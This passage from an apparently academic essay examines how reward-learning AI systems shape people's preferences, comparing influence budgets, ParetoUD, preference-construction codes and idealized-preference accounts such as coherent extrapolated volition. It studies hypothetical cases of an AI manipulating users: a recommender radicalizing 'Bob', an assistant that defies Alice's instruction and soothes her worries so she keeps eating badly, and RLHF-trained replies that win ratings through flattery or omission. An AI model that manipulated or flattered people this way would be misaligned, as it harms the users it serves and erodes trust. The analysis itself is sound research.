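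Even a wide range can be enough for a decision. If the internet company had promised to share data only if two-thirds of its customers wanted it to, a range of 40% to 65% would rule out sharing, assuming that the customers who follow the default have preferences and that no customers choose against the default whichever way it is set. If the company had promised to follow the majority, the range would be too wide, because it includes figures on both sides of 50%, and the company would have to decide what to do about the customers who go along with whatever it sets.

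A reward learner for one person can keep the rankings that hold under every wording, such as a preference for fewer spills at the same speed. Asking in several ways can also show that the time the person would wait to avoid a spill ranges from, say, 5 seconds to 40, depending on the wording. But the answers usually don't determine which figure in that range the robot should use.

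## Standards for acceptable influence

A questioner that can't avoid influencing people can still do it in better or worse ways. Suppose Nadia is inclined to accept a job in another city, and an AI careers assistant asks her about it before she replies. It might ask who would take her father to his weekly hospital appointments, a problem she had not thought about. Or it might ask how she feels knowing that one in ten people who take such a job leave within a year. She already knew that nine in ten stay, which is the same fact. Both questions would reduce her interest in the job equally, and in either case she would turn it down.

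Most people would accept the question about her father, which is a reminder, but have doubts about the other, which influences her through its wording. A standard for influence should explain the difference. Some proposed standards limit how far a person's preferences may move. Others require that the person would agree to the change both before and after it, set rules for how a questioner should help someone form a preference, or depend on how the influence works.

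### Limits on how far preferences move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model people whose preferences can change while a system deals with them. At each step the person is in a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function. The model gives a probability for what happens next to both the world (s) and the person:

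P(next s, next θ | s, θ, action)

This allows an action, such as asking a question, to change the reward function itself, which the usual formula for reward learning does not.

To say that a system influenced someone, one has to say compared with what. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of inaction, under which the system does nothing at every step. The person's preferences may still change under this policy, and the probabilities of the different courses they could take are the "natural reward evolution". A policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

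P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best for that objective influences the person, whether or not the influence is intended. For example, rewarding a system only for acting unpredictably would count as creating such an incentive if unpredictable behaviour happened to change people's preferences.

Both of the assistant's questions influence Nadia on this definition. That is no criticism of either, since some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, exist to influence people. But it is hard to get from the definition to a verdict, as two examples from the same article show. Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he reverts to his old self. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out,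 which energizes her, or leave her alone, which leaves her tired. The same numbers describe how both people rate the system's actions:

| | System does nothing | System shows the content or nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was, or Diana when tired | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist, or Diana when energized | −100 | 100 |

Each version of the person rates every situation this way. The original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and the energized Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

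Many people would side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana. But the two examples have the same actions, ratings and transitions, so any rule that uses only these has to treat them alike. A rule that protects Bob also leaves Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues are not certain that nudging Diana is right, since it may be paternalistic. They also accept that a fuller description might tell the two cases apart, but they doubt that designers could put everything relevant into the ratings. Bob and Diana differ mostly in how the change comes about, which the numbers don't record.

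Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard preference change as normal and would cap it. They compare the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀ and measure the gap between the preferences that each would produce at step t:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here E[θₜ | π] is the preference state to expect at step t under π, and d is some measure of distance. The system must keep within two limits:

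Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is an influence budget for the whole interaction, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Oddly, the formula counts a lasting change more heavily the earlier it occurs. Suppose the assistant asks Nadia ten questions, and the gap is the drop in her preference for the job on a scale from 0 to 1. If one question lowers her preference by 0.3 and the effect lasts, asking it first produces ten gaps of 0.3, for a total of 3, while asking it last produces a total of 0.3. A budget of 1 would therefore forbid the question at the start of the conversation and allow it at the end, although Nadia would leave with the same preference. The designer could avoid this by continuing to count after the conversation. Kanwal and Tran also intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits only the size of the gap, and a system could reach that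 limit with one question.

Another problem is that the formula averages before it measures the distance. If a question made half of the people who heard it keener on a job by 0.3 and the other half less keen by 0.3, the average would not move and the measured distance would be zero. The definition that Carroll and colleagues use would detect this, because it compares whole distributions. It could still miss a case like the two framings of the career question that swayed equal numbers of people in opposite directions and so left the distribution of careers unchanged.

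A budget seems most useful as protection against gradual influence. A system that talks to someone every day for a year could change their outlook through hundreds of questions, none of which looks objectionable. But Nadia's two cases count the same against a budget, because the reminder and the wording move her equally far.

### The choice of baseline

If the assistant had stayed silent, Nadia would have taken the job, so either question moves her 0.3 away from that baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting and that an educational system, for example, might be compared with a human tutor. By analogy, the assistant could be compared with a good careers adviser, who would have asked about Nadia's family.

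Her preference for the job would then have dropped by 0.3 under the baseline too, so the reminder uses none of the budget. Silence now uses some of it, because it leaves her 0.3 keener on the job than the adviser would have. The wording also uses none of the budget, because it happens to leave her preference exactly where the adviser would have left it. The new baseline corrects the result for the reminder but fails to count the influence of the wording.

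Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when people's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. For example, a budget measured from the expected course of an addiction would limit how much a system could help.

It is not always clear what doing nothing would mean, since a news recommender, for example, has to show people something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a site that ranks items by users' votes would probably show it, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

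Researchers can sometimes measure a baseline by taking a system away. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomized study before the 2018 American elections in which some people gave up Facebook. They followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. An experiment like this estimates the average effect on a group, so it doesn't show what any one person would have wanted without Facebook. People who stop using it after years may also differ from people who never started.

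When asking constructs a preference, there may be no earlier preference to compare it with, so a silent baseline has the same gap as a silent default policy. This gap does not appear in the model because the person is always in some state θ with a complete set of ratings.

### Agreement between earlier and later selves

Another approach avoids measuring influence and asks whether anybody has a complaint. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reachable version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction. Write EU(θ, π) for the total reward to be expected from policy π, as rated throughout by the version of the person in state θ. The condition is

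EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, inaction) for every reachable θ

The system must pick a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the rest. The combined rule is called ParetoUD.

One advantage of the rule is that nobody has to compare how strongly different selves feel. Each self uses its own ratings to compare the policy with inaction. If a system instead adds up ratings as the person's state changes, Bob's later enthusiasm can outweigh his earlier objection. The earlier Bob might respond by rating the content lower, but the later Bob could then rate it higher, with no natural end to the escalation.

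Inaction always passes the test, since it is being compared with itself, which is a tie for every version of the person. It is often the only policy that passes. Each time the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, his original ratings give it −100 instead of 10, a loss of 110. No policy that ever shows him the content can make up for this, so only inaction passes. By the same calculation, any policy under which the trainer ever nudges Diana fails.

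Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They overstate this slightly when they say inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, because inaction fails whenever another passing policy is better for someone and worse for nobody. Their practical worry is still fair, because a state counts as reachable if any policy could produce it, including a manipulative one that no one intends to use. A version of Bob who would exist only if the system misled him can therefore veto a policy that would teach him to check his sources.

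Nadia's case shows how much depends on how the selves are described. Suppose she would rate taking the job at 10 and staying at 4 before the reminder, but at 2 and 8 after it. She takes the job if the assistant says nothing and stays if it reminds her. Her earlier self rates staying 6 points lower than taking the job, so the rule forbids the reminder. It also forbids the wording if the wording changes her ratings in the same way.

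But Nadia cared about her father all along, and the reminder only corrected her beliefs about what the move would involve. A designer who kept beliefs separate from preferences could rate both outcomes by what Nadia cares about, given the facts. Staying would then score higher for her earlier self too, so the reminder would pass. The wording would still fail if it changed how much she minds the risk. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief should usually not count as a change in reward, but they point out that existing reward-learning methods mix the two, and they expect separating them to be very difficult.

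Even unanimous agreement can be a poor test. In a less realistic example from the same article, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD allows this policy because every version of Charlie rates the result at least as highly as inaction. The authors mark the policy as hard to assess. Frightening people into better habits might sometimes be justified, but ParetoUD doesn't take the use of fear into account.

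### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

ParetoUD is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The others differ mainly in which version of the person judges the system's actions. One of their examples is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it.

| Objective | Who judges each action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
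| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that moment | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, and his later ratings outweigh his objection |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | The same, with Bob's original view ignored |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Derek becomes a poet and is miserable; someone who already believes conspiracy theories is kept that way |
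| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Derek still becomes a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, provided their preferences develop as they would have anyway | The system can't help anyone improve their preferences and may do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, with no thought for later steps | The system serves clickbait |
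| Privileged reward | One version that the designer selects | The designer may select the wrong one |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable version | Inaction is often the only option |

They work out the best policies for five examples and mark each policy as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. Only the two most cautious objectives, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, avoid an undesirable mark. The policies listed for constrained real-time reward amount to inaction in all five examples, and those for ParetoUD do so in every example except Charlie. They say the marks are their own moral judgments. The five invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

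A myopic objective seems a natural way to remove the incentive for influence, because a system that ignores the future gains nothing by cultivating preferences that will be easier to satisfy later. This works in Bob's case. Under real-time reward, showing him conspiracy theories for two steps earns −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so influence yields more reward only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two sets of preferences and no way back from the second. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

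Clickbait is the opposite case. It gets a high rating now but disillusions users later, so a system will serve it if it plans over a short period but not if it plans over a long one. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer-term recommendations. A designer therefore can't remove every incentive to influence people just by changing how far ahead the system plans.

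### Rules for constructing a preference well

The standards so far are for deciding which of a person's possible preferences should count, taking those preferences as given. Researchers who estimate the value of environmental goods have concentrated on how a questioner should help people form a preference. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) propose a "building code", a set of guidelines meant to prevent faults in that process.

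Gregory and colleagues had already set out a detailed procedure, intended for disputes such as how much a company should pay for polluting a lake. Its main rules are:

1. Ask the people affected which aspects of the matter they care about, and list these before asking for any values. For the lake, the list might include scenery, genetic diversity, health and jobs.
2. Get the facts from experts, and ask the public only about values, in terms they can readily understand, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach.
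3. Have people rate each aspect separately, for example from 0 to 100 over a stated range, and then say how much each aspect matters compared with the others.
4. Check the answers against one another. Someone who thinks a change in A is twice as good as a change in B, and B four times as good as C, should think A eight times as good as C.
5. Leave out considerations that are legally or ethically irrelevant to the decision, even if people feel strongly about them.
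6. Ask the question that the decision depends on. If the polluter has to pay, asking residents what they would pay is the wrong question.
7. Recalculate the result with somewhat different ratings and weights, and go back to people about the ones that make a large difference.

The first and third rules are based on the idea that people simplify complicated choices, usually without noticing, and so leave out things they care about. The sixth rule is partly a response to refusals. In one study, 35% of respondents declined to name a sum for cleaner air or gave zero, though they reported on other scales that they valued it highly.

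Another rule comes from an experiment that John Payne presented at a workshop, as recorded in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000). Payne and his colleagues asked people in Texas and North Carolina what they would pay for five programmes: clearer air at the Grand Canyon, protection for migratory birds, protection for salmon, prevention of oil spills, and the return of red wolves to the Great Smoky Mountains. Although everyone knew from the start that there would be five, people offered much more for a programme when it came first than when it came later.

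Some of this drop is reasonable, since people who have just promised money for birds have less left for salmon. But the order also affected the total, which it should not have done, since by the end everyone had valued all five programmes. People who valued oil spills first (the most highly valued programme) and wolves second (the least) offered more for the other three than people who valued wolves first and oil spills second. Payne concluded that reminding people of their budget and the alternatives may not be enough, and that they may need to practise by valuing something else first.

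Julie Hewitt of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who discussed this work at the same workshop, noticed that an agency could also use such a rule to get the figure it wants. It could ask about other programmes first to get a low figure, or do the opposite to get a high one. She also questioned whether the later answers are closer to the truth. If people construct the figure, the practice question can be justified only by the thinking it encourages.

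According to Hewitt, the building code covers eight stages of construction, with several possible problems and remedies at each. One problem is a myopic decision frame, in which people consider one thing in isolation. This might explain why they offer less for a package than for its parts added together. But Hewitt suggested that they might instead expect a discount for buying in bulk, so someone who values one programme at 10 and another at 15 might offer 22 for both. A questioner who corrected this as a fault would override a sensible answer.

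She worried more about the discretion that a code gives to the people applying it. She said it made her nervous to hear survey designers explain that they had dropped a question because the answers made no sense. If researchers have to ask people how much they value something, they should not be too sure what a sensible answer would look like.

There is little direct evidence that following such a code produces better preferences. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a test with two oyster habitat managers, who practised the methods on a familiar decision before using them on a real one. Their final weights seemed free of the prominence effect, the tendency to give the most important attribute more weight when choosing between options than when stating trade-offs. But the test had only two participants, and avoiding one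 known distortion doesn't guarantee that the rest of the procedure had no influence on their preferences.

The rules also depend on what the answers are for. Payne and colleagues distinguish between valuation for design and valuation for prediction. In an example from Gregory and colleagues, a survey meant to predict a public vote on restoring a habitat should include whatever will sway the voters, such as anger at a careless chemical company. A survey meant to set compensation under a law that ignores blame should leave the anger out. A reward learner often has to predict what Nadia will say next and also decide what to aim for on her behalf, and the same question may not suit both purposes.

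Under rules like these, the assistant should ask about Nadia's father, and would be at fault if it didn't, because the first step is to find out what she cares about. The assistant could also describe the risk of leaving in both ways and see whether her preference changes. If it does, her attitude to the risk is unsettled, and the assistant should record that instead of either answer. These rules separate the two cases more clearly than any standard so far. But the full procedure involves several groups of people and long discussions, which would take too much time for a decision like choosing a restaurant. It also gives considerable power to whoever draws up the list. A recruitment company, for example, might decide that family is irrelevant to a question about jobs.

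### Influence through reasons and influence around them

Judging whether a particular question was fair requires looking at how it changed the person's mind, which rules for a whole procedure don't settle. Nora Ammann, whose work Carroll and colleagues cite, calls this the problem of legitimate value change, because people's values are malleable and only some ways of changing them seem legitimate. Preventing change can be illegitimate too. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences when he approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought, and keeps encouraging those habits even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

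One test is whether the influence would survive an explanation. The assistant could tell Nadia that it asked about her father because she hadn't mentioned him, and the appointments would matter as much as before. If it told her that it mentioned the people who leave because this puts applicants off, she would have a reason to discount the effect. She might not succeed, since framing effects often persist when people see both descriptions. But she would have good grounds for complaint if the assistant needed to hide why it chose its words.

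A related test is whether the question gives the person a reason. The appointments count against moving by Nadia's own standards. The risk of leaving does too, and although she already knew about it, the new wording may still tell her something new, because wording can itself carry information, as McKenzie and colleagues point out. Nadia might reasonably suppose that an assistant would mention the leavers only if one in ten were unusually many. That inference is useful if it is correct, but if one in ten is ordinary for such jobs, the wording has misled her without a false statement. Whether the wording is fair therefore depends on what the assistant knows.

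Reminders can also influence people unfairly. Suppose Nadia's sister lives near their father and has offered to drive him, and the assistant knows this but asks only about the appointments. The question would be relevant and accurate, but it would still steer Nadia, as the one-sided questions in Li's simulated shop steered customers. The reminder in the original story is acceptable partly because nothing suggests that the assistant is withholding a consideration on the other side.

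Kanwal and Tran turn the concern about truth into a constraint they call epistemic integrity. For every belief b that a person's preferences depend on, the expected error must not grow from one step to the next:

E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

A standard against creating false beliefs covers factual errors but not moral disagreements. It would rule out a lie about the job, or wording that gave Nadia a false idea of how risky the job is compared with others. But the standard applies to beliefs one at a time. A series of true reminders that all favor the same choice can make each belief more accurate while giving the person a lopsided view of the decision.

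Two more of their constraints concern the person's later situation. Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system creates between layers of preference, which run from immediate wants through practical goals and identity to general values. The cost adds up over time:

J = D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + … + γᵀD(T) ≤ ε

D(t) is the conflict between the layers at step t, γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most conflict allowed. This limit initially counts against the reminder, because Nadia's ambition and her devotion to her father did not conflict while she had forgotten the appointments. A strict limit could discourage a system from raising the considerations that people most need to face, though the measured conflict stays small if Nadia resolves it quickly.

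Under the other constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, the system should preserve people's options when it is unsure what they want. For example, the assistant might suggest that Nadia ask the employer for another week. Keeping her options open reduces the damage any one question can do, whichever way it pushes her. Kanwal and Tran describe the constraint only in words and give no formula for when an option is worth preserving.

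### Approval that the system has produced

It is tempting to leave the verdict to the person affected. If Nadia later looks back and is glad that the assistant asked, its influence may seem justified. Kanwal and Tran include a constraint of this kind, reflective endorsement. It limits how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events, judged from their preferences at the end:

dissatisfaction(events, θ at time T) ≤ ε

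The difficulty is that the system helped produce the preferences at time T. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and instructs an AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied. By then she endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her at the start.

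Suppose the system acts once and Bob then rates the action. He gives it 10 if it does nothing and he stays the same, but 100 if it shows him the conspiracy theory and he becomes a believer. A system that seeks his later approval will therefore influence him at the first opportunity, even if it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, since people rate a chatbot's reply after reading it. A reply can then earn a good rating by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

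The choice blindness experiments suggest that people may give their approval even more easily than this. Wu's raters seldom objected to choices they had never made, so people will probably also go along with a decision that a question nudged them into. Nadia might well endorse turning down the job in either version of the story, so her approval doesn't distinguish the reminder from the wording.

Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. This would help if the system's influence fades, but not in the case of Alice, whose satisfaction lasts. Requiring the initial Alice to approve as well would protect her, but it would bring back the veto that made ParetoUD so restrictive. It would also block changes that people oppose beforehand and are right to welcome later. Asking what she would approve of under ideal conditions is a different proposal and has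 its own difficulties.

Regret is better evidence than approval. If Nadia regrets her decision even though the assistant helped shape the preferences by which she judges it, something has probably gone wrong. This resembles the earlier finding that an answer against the default is more informative than one that follows it. Her approval is stronger evidence if she gives it after learning why the assistant asked what it did and hearing the considerations on the other side.

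Other constraints might rule out what Alice's assistant did even if the endorsement test does not. If it soothed her by making her underestimate the danger to her health, it violated epistemic integrity, and if it changed her outlook a great deal, it may have exceeded its influence budget. But if it said only true things and changed her outlook slowly, it could be faulted only for how it persuaded her. For a system that asks questions, the most defensible approach is probably to require a fair procedure and an honest account of why it asked each question, and to limit its total influence in case judgments about its methods are wrong.

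| Standard | Permits | Forbids | Presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on effect | Any influence that is small enough, including a slight push from loaded wording | Large changes, including welcome ones | A baseline, and a way to measure distance between preferences |
| Agreement among selves | Changes that every reachable version of the person likes at least as much as inaction | Any change to which one version objects | Knowledge of every version's ratings, and a line between beliefs and preferences |
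| Quality of construction | Raising neglected considerations as part of a balanced procedure | One-sided questions, and reliance on answers that change with the wording | Someone to write the rules and decide what is relevant |
| Legitimacy of the route | Open influence through accurate and fairly selected reasons | Deception, hidden pressure and selective reminders | A judgment about what counts as a reason, and knowledge of why a question worked |

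## Appeals to reflective and idealized preferences

A person's later approval is a poor test of influence when the system has helped to produce it. Many philosophers would instead ask what the person would want after careful, well-informed reflection, whether or not they ever do the reflecting. This is called an idealized preference. On this view, the idealized preference is the one that counts, and an answer that changes with the wording is a mistake that reflection would correct.

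If this is right, a reward learner has something to discover even when people construct their everyday answers. But the reply works only if a person would reach the same preferences however they reflected.

### What different accounts idealize

The philosopher Richard Brandt set out one version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings relevant information to mind at the moments when it bears on the desire. Someone who avoids all dogs because one bit them in childhood might lose the aversion after enough reminders of how rarely dogs bite. Brandt was in effect describing a neutral way for people to question themselves, because he wanted the procedure to be free of values and to rely on information alone, without loaded language, rewards, punishments or anyone's prestige.

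Peter Railton's 1986 version appeals to what a fully informed self would want the actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. This version avoids Thoma's problem about the books, because someone who knew everything could still want their ignorant self to read one.

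Both are full-information accounts. On these accounts, a person's informed desires make something good for them and are not just evidence that it was already good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the accounts to John Stuart Mill's test of asking people who know two pleasures which one they prefer.

John Rawls described a different process in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with considered judgments, the ones they make when they are calm and have nothing to gain. They look for principles that explain these judgments, and where the two conflict, they keep revising one or the other until they agree. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium. He was writing about justice, but people can treat their own goals in the same way. For example, someone who believes that money doesn't matter much, but notices that they have turned down every badly paid job,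 has to give up the belief or start choosing differently.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the best-known appeal to idealized preferences in AI safety, proposes a goal for a superintelligent AI acting for all humankind. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". Coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

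Much of the result of Yudkowsky's extrapolation depends on the clause about the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Facts about Steve wouldn't have been enough to exclude it, so the extrapolation has to favour one part of Fred over another.

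Yudkowsky also names three ways an extrapolation can go badly. "Spread" means its result is unpredictable. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would want a banana only if they didn't get one. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If the distance is great, they would find the result incomprehensible.

### How the facts reach the person

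Full information has to reach the person in some form. In a 1988 article on Brandt's definition of "good", David Velleman pointed out that the same facts can be represented in different ways, which may affect a person's desires differently. Brandt's requirement of vividness doesn't specify which representation to use. Someone considering an operation could picture nine patients who are alive after five years, or the family of a tenth who died. Both pictures are accurate, and either could be made vivid. Showing the person both would still require choosing which to show first and how long to spend on each.

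The problem is worse when the options are whole lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. To compare lives properly, an informed adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, which reconstructs the argument, distinguishes two ways of finding out. In one, a "serial" adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. But village life feels different to someone who remembers ten cities than to someone who has never left the village, so what the adviser learns about a life depends on which lives came before it.

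An "amnesia" adviser forgets each life before starting the next, so the order of the lives doesn't affect how each is experienced. The adviser then has a separate verdict from inside each life, and the verdicts may conflict. Combining them takes a rule that full information doesn't supply. Gwern replies that the argument requires an adviser who never makes a mistake, a standard no ethical system could meet. That is a fair defence of using imperfect advisers, but it doesn't help much here, because to call one of two conflicting verdicts a mistake, we need some way to tell which one is wrong.

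Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness changes a person's tastes, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that no personality was left to prefer one of them.

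Rosati also doubted that people would care what such an adviser wanted. A tactless person's adviser needs empathy to understand how she hurts her friends. If the tactless person has none herself, she may care as little about the adviser's wishes as someone who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that the arguments don't affect accounts that require less, such as knowing only what the person is capable of knowing. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* likewise separates informed preferences from ideal ones and defends only the informed kind. This more modest version is more believable, but it gives presentation a larger role, because if a person can't take in everything, somebody has to decide what they hear about.

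### Two orders of the same considerations

The central objection can now be put exactly. Write r(σ) for the view that a person settles on after reflection, where σ is the route: the order, wording and manner in which the considerations come up. The considerations themselves are the same on every route. An idealized preference can serve as a single target only if

r(σ) is the same for every acceptable route σ

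This is policy-invariance again, applied to reflection instead of questioning. Reflection consists largely of people asking themselves questions, so there is no obvious reason why it should escape the order effects that pollsters find. Rawls allowed that the course of reflection might affect where a person ends up, but thought it useless to speculate about this in his book. Commenters on Trott's post *Alignment*, which proposes that an AI do what a person would have wanted after long consideration, recall a similar objection to Yudkowsky, that someone's mood when they hear an argument may affect how much they trust it.

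An invented example shows how this could happen without any false beliefs. Tomas has offers from a bank and a medical school. His parents once lost their home to debt, which counts in favour of the bank with a strength of 4. A surgeon saved his closest friend, which counts in favour of medicine with a strength of 3. Whichever of these he thinks about first gives him an idea of what a career is for, and he judges the other in that light. A consideration that goes against his current leaning therefore gets only half its strength. Positive scores favour the bank and negative ones favour medicine:

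| Order | After the first consideration | After the second | After going over both again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, then friend | 4 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Friend, then debt | −3 | −3 + 2 = −1 | −1 |

Tomas chooses the bank on one route and medical school on the other, although he considers the same facts on both. Further thought doesn't change either choice, because he keeps giving full weight to whatever supports the option he already leans toward, so he could reach reflective equilibrium either way.

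A defender of idealization might call the halving a bias and remove it. The score would then be 4 − 3 = 1 in either order, and Tomas would choose the bank. This works here because the example fixes the strengths in advance. If Tomas works out how much a lost home matters only while thinking about it, there may be no earlier figure of 4 to restore. The halving also may not be a bias, because someone who has concluded that a career is mainly for helping people can reasonably think that salaries matter less.

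Order doesn't always matter in this model. If the debt had a strength of 7, starting with the friend would give −3 + 3.5 = 0.5. Tomas would then lean slightly towards the bank, and when he went over everything again he would reach 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, the same score as if he had started with the debt. The stronger consideration wins in either order if it is more than twice as strong as the weaker one.

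A system that chose the order for Tomas could choose his career through it, and he would endorse the result. Fixing the order in advance, as with Armstrong and colleagues' default policy, would only give that choice to whoever fixed it.

### Whether deliberation weakens framing effects

If framing effects were errors that reflection corrects, people who thought harder or knew more should show smaller ones. The evidence is mixed. In 2003 Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir compared people who enjoy hard thinking with people who don't. When each person saw only one version of a problem, the two groups were about equally susceptible to its framing. Those who enjoy hard thinking were more consistent only when they saw both versions, and they seem to have noticed the connection and made their answers match. This is some evidence that reflection reduces inconsistency, but it also shows that a thoughtful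 person who sees only one version may not realize that another would have led them to a different answer.

Professional philosophers are closer than most people to the reflective people these theories imagine. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In reflective equilibrium, principles are supposed to help correct judgments about cases. If the order of the cases affects both, they can fit together well and still depend on the order.

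In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested a version of the disease problem as well as moral dilemmas. Making participants pause and consider other descriptions of the case did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue or a stable prior opinion about it were no less affected. But a short pause in a questionnaire is very different from years of reflection, so the study mainly casts doubt on quick remedies and on people's claims that they have already thought the matter through.

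Discussion with others looks more promising. James Druckman reported in 2004 that framing effects shrank, and often disappeared, when people discussed a problem in groups whose members had read opposite versions of it. Reading a competing description also shrank them. This supports Yudkowsky's decision to include growing up together in the extrapolation, and it suggests that a lone user talking to one chatbot is poorly placed to reflect.

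Agreement after discussion doesn't prove that people have found a preference they already had, just as convergence within groups didn't prove it for Ariely's bidders. A stronger test would be to present the same considerations to many separate groups in different orders and see whether they all reach the same view.

### Counting only what survives every route

One reply to the objection is to accept that different routes of reflection can lead to different preferences, and to keep only the preferences they share. If Tomas would reject a life of crime on every reasonable route, we can safely conclude that he doesn't want one. This is Bernheim and Rangel's method with routes of reflection in place of frames. A commenter on Gwern's reconstruction reaches a similar position, arguing that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two are incomparable.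 An account of well-being need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of "bald" need not classify every head.

How much is left depends on how strongly the routes diverge. Suppose each of the two considerations in Tomas's model can have any whole-number strength from 1 to 10, which gives 100 combinations. If he halves whatever goes against his leaning, the order doesn't affect his final choice in 40 of them. If he reduces it by only a quarter, the number is 70. The exact figures matter little because the example is invented, but in both cases the order changes the choice when the considerations are close in strength, which is where a reward learner most needs help.

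Finding out which views survive is also difficult. Tomas can't try both routes himself, because after the first he already has a leaning, and in the model, reviewing the same considerations in another order won't dislodge it. A system would have to predict what he would have concluded on routes he never took. Ten considerations can come in more than 3.6 million orders, even with the wording fixed. Somebody also has to decide which routes are reasonable, as with Bernheim and Rangel's frames.

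Yudkowsky's proposal includes a cautious version of this reply. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for them to decide. It needs less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. For example, an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy it. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

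These safeguards work better for preventing disasters than for choosing careers. Almost every version of Tomas would object to an AI that destroyed the world, but each of the two settled versions might object to the other's career, so the safeguards could block both. The measure of spread can also miss the problem. Tomas is perfectly predictable once the order is known, so a system that extrapolated him in only one order would find no spread and report a clear volition. It would have to extrapolate him in both orders to detect the problem.

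Some people don't think reflection has to produce a unique answer. In the discussion of Trott's post, one commenter accepts that values depend on the path reflection takes, but argues that humanity would love many of the possible outcomes, so picking one at random would still be a very good result. Another suggests extrapolating only a moderate distance, because people thinking for ten times as long with ten times the information might all move in roughly the same direction, even if unlimited reflection would eventually lead them to different values.

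Choosing at random and stopping early are both sensible if the alternative is a bad outcome for everyone. But adopting either means giving up the idea that framing effects are errors, because neither identifies which of the good outcomes a person really wants. The designer also has to set the odds for a random choice or decide when to stop.

### Letting people choose how to reflect

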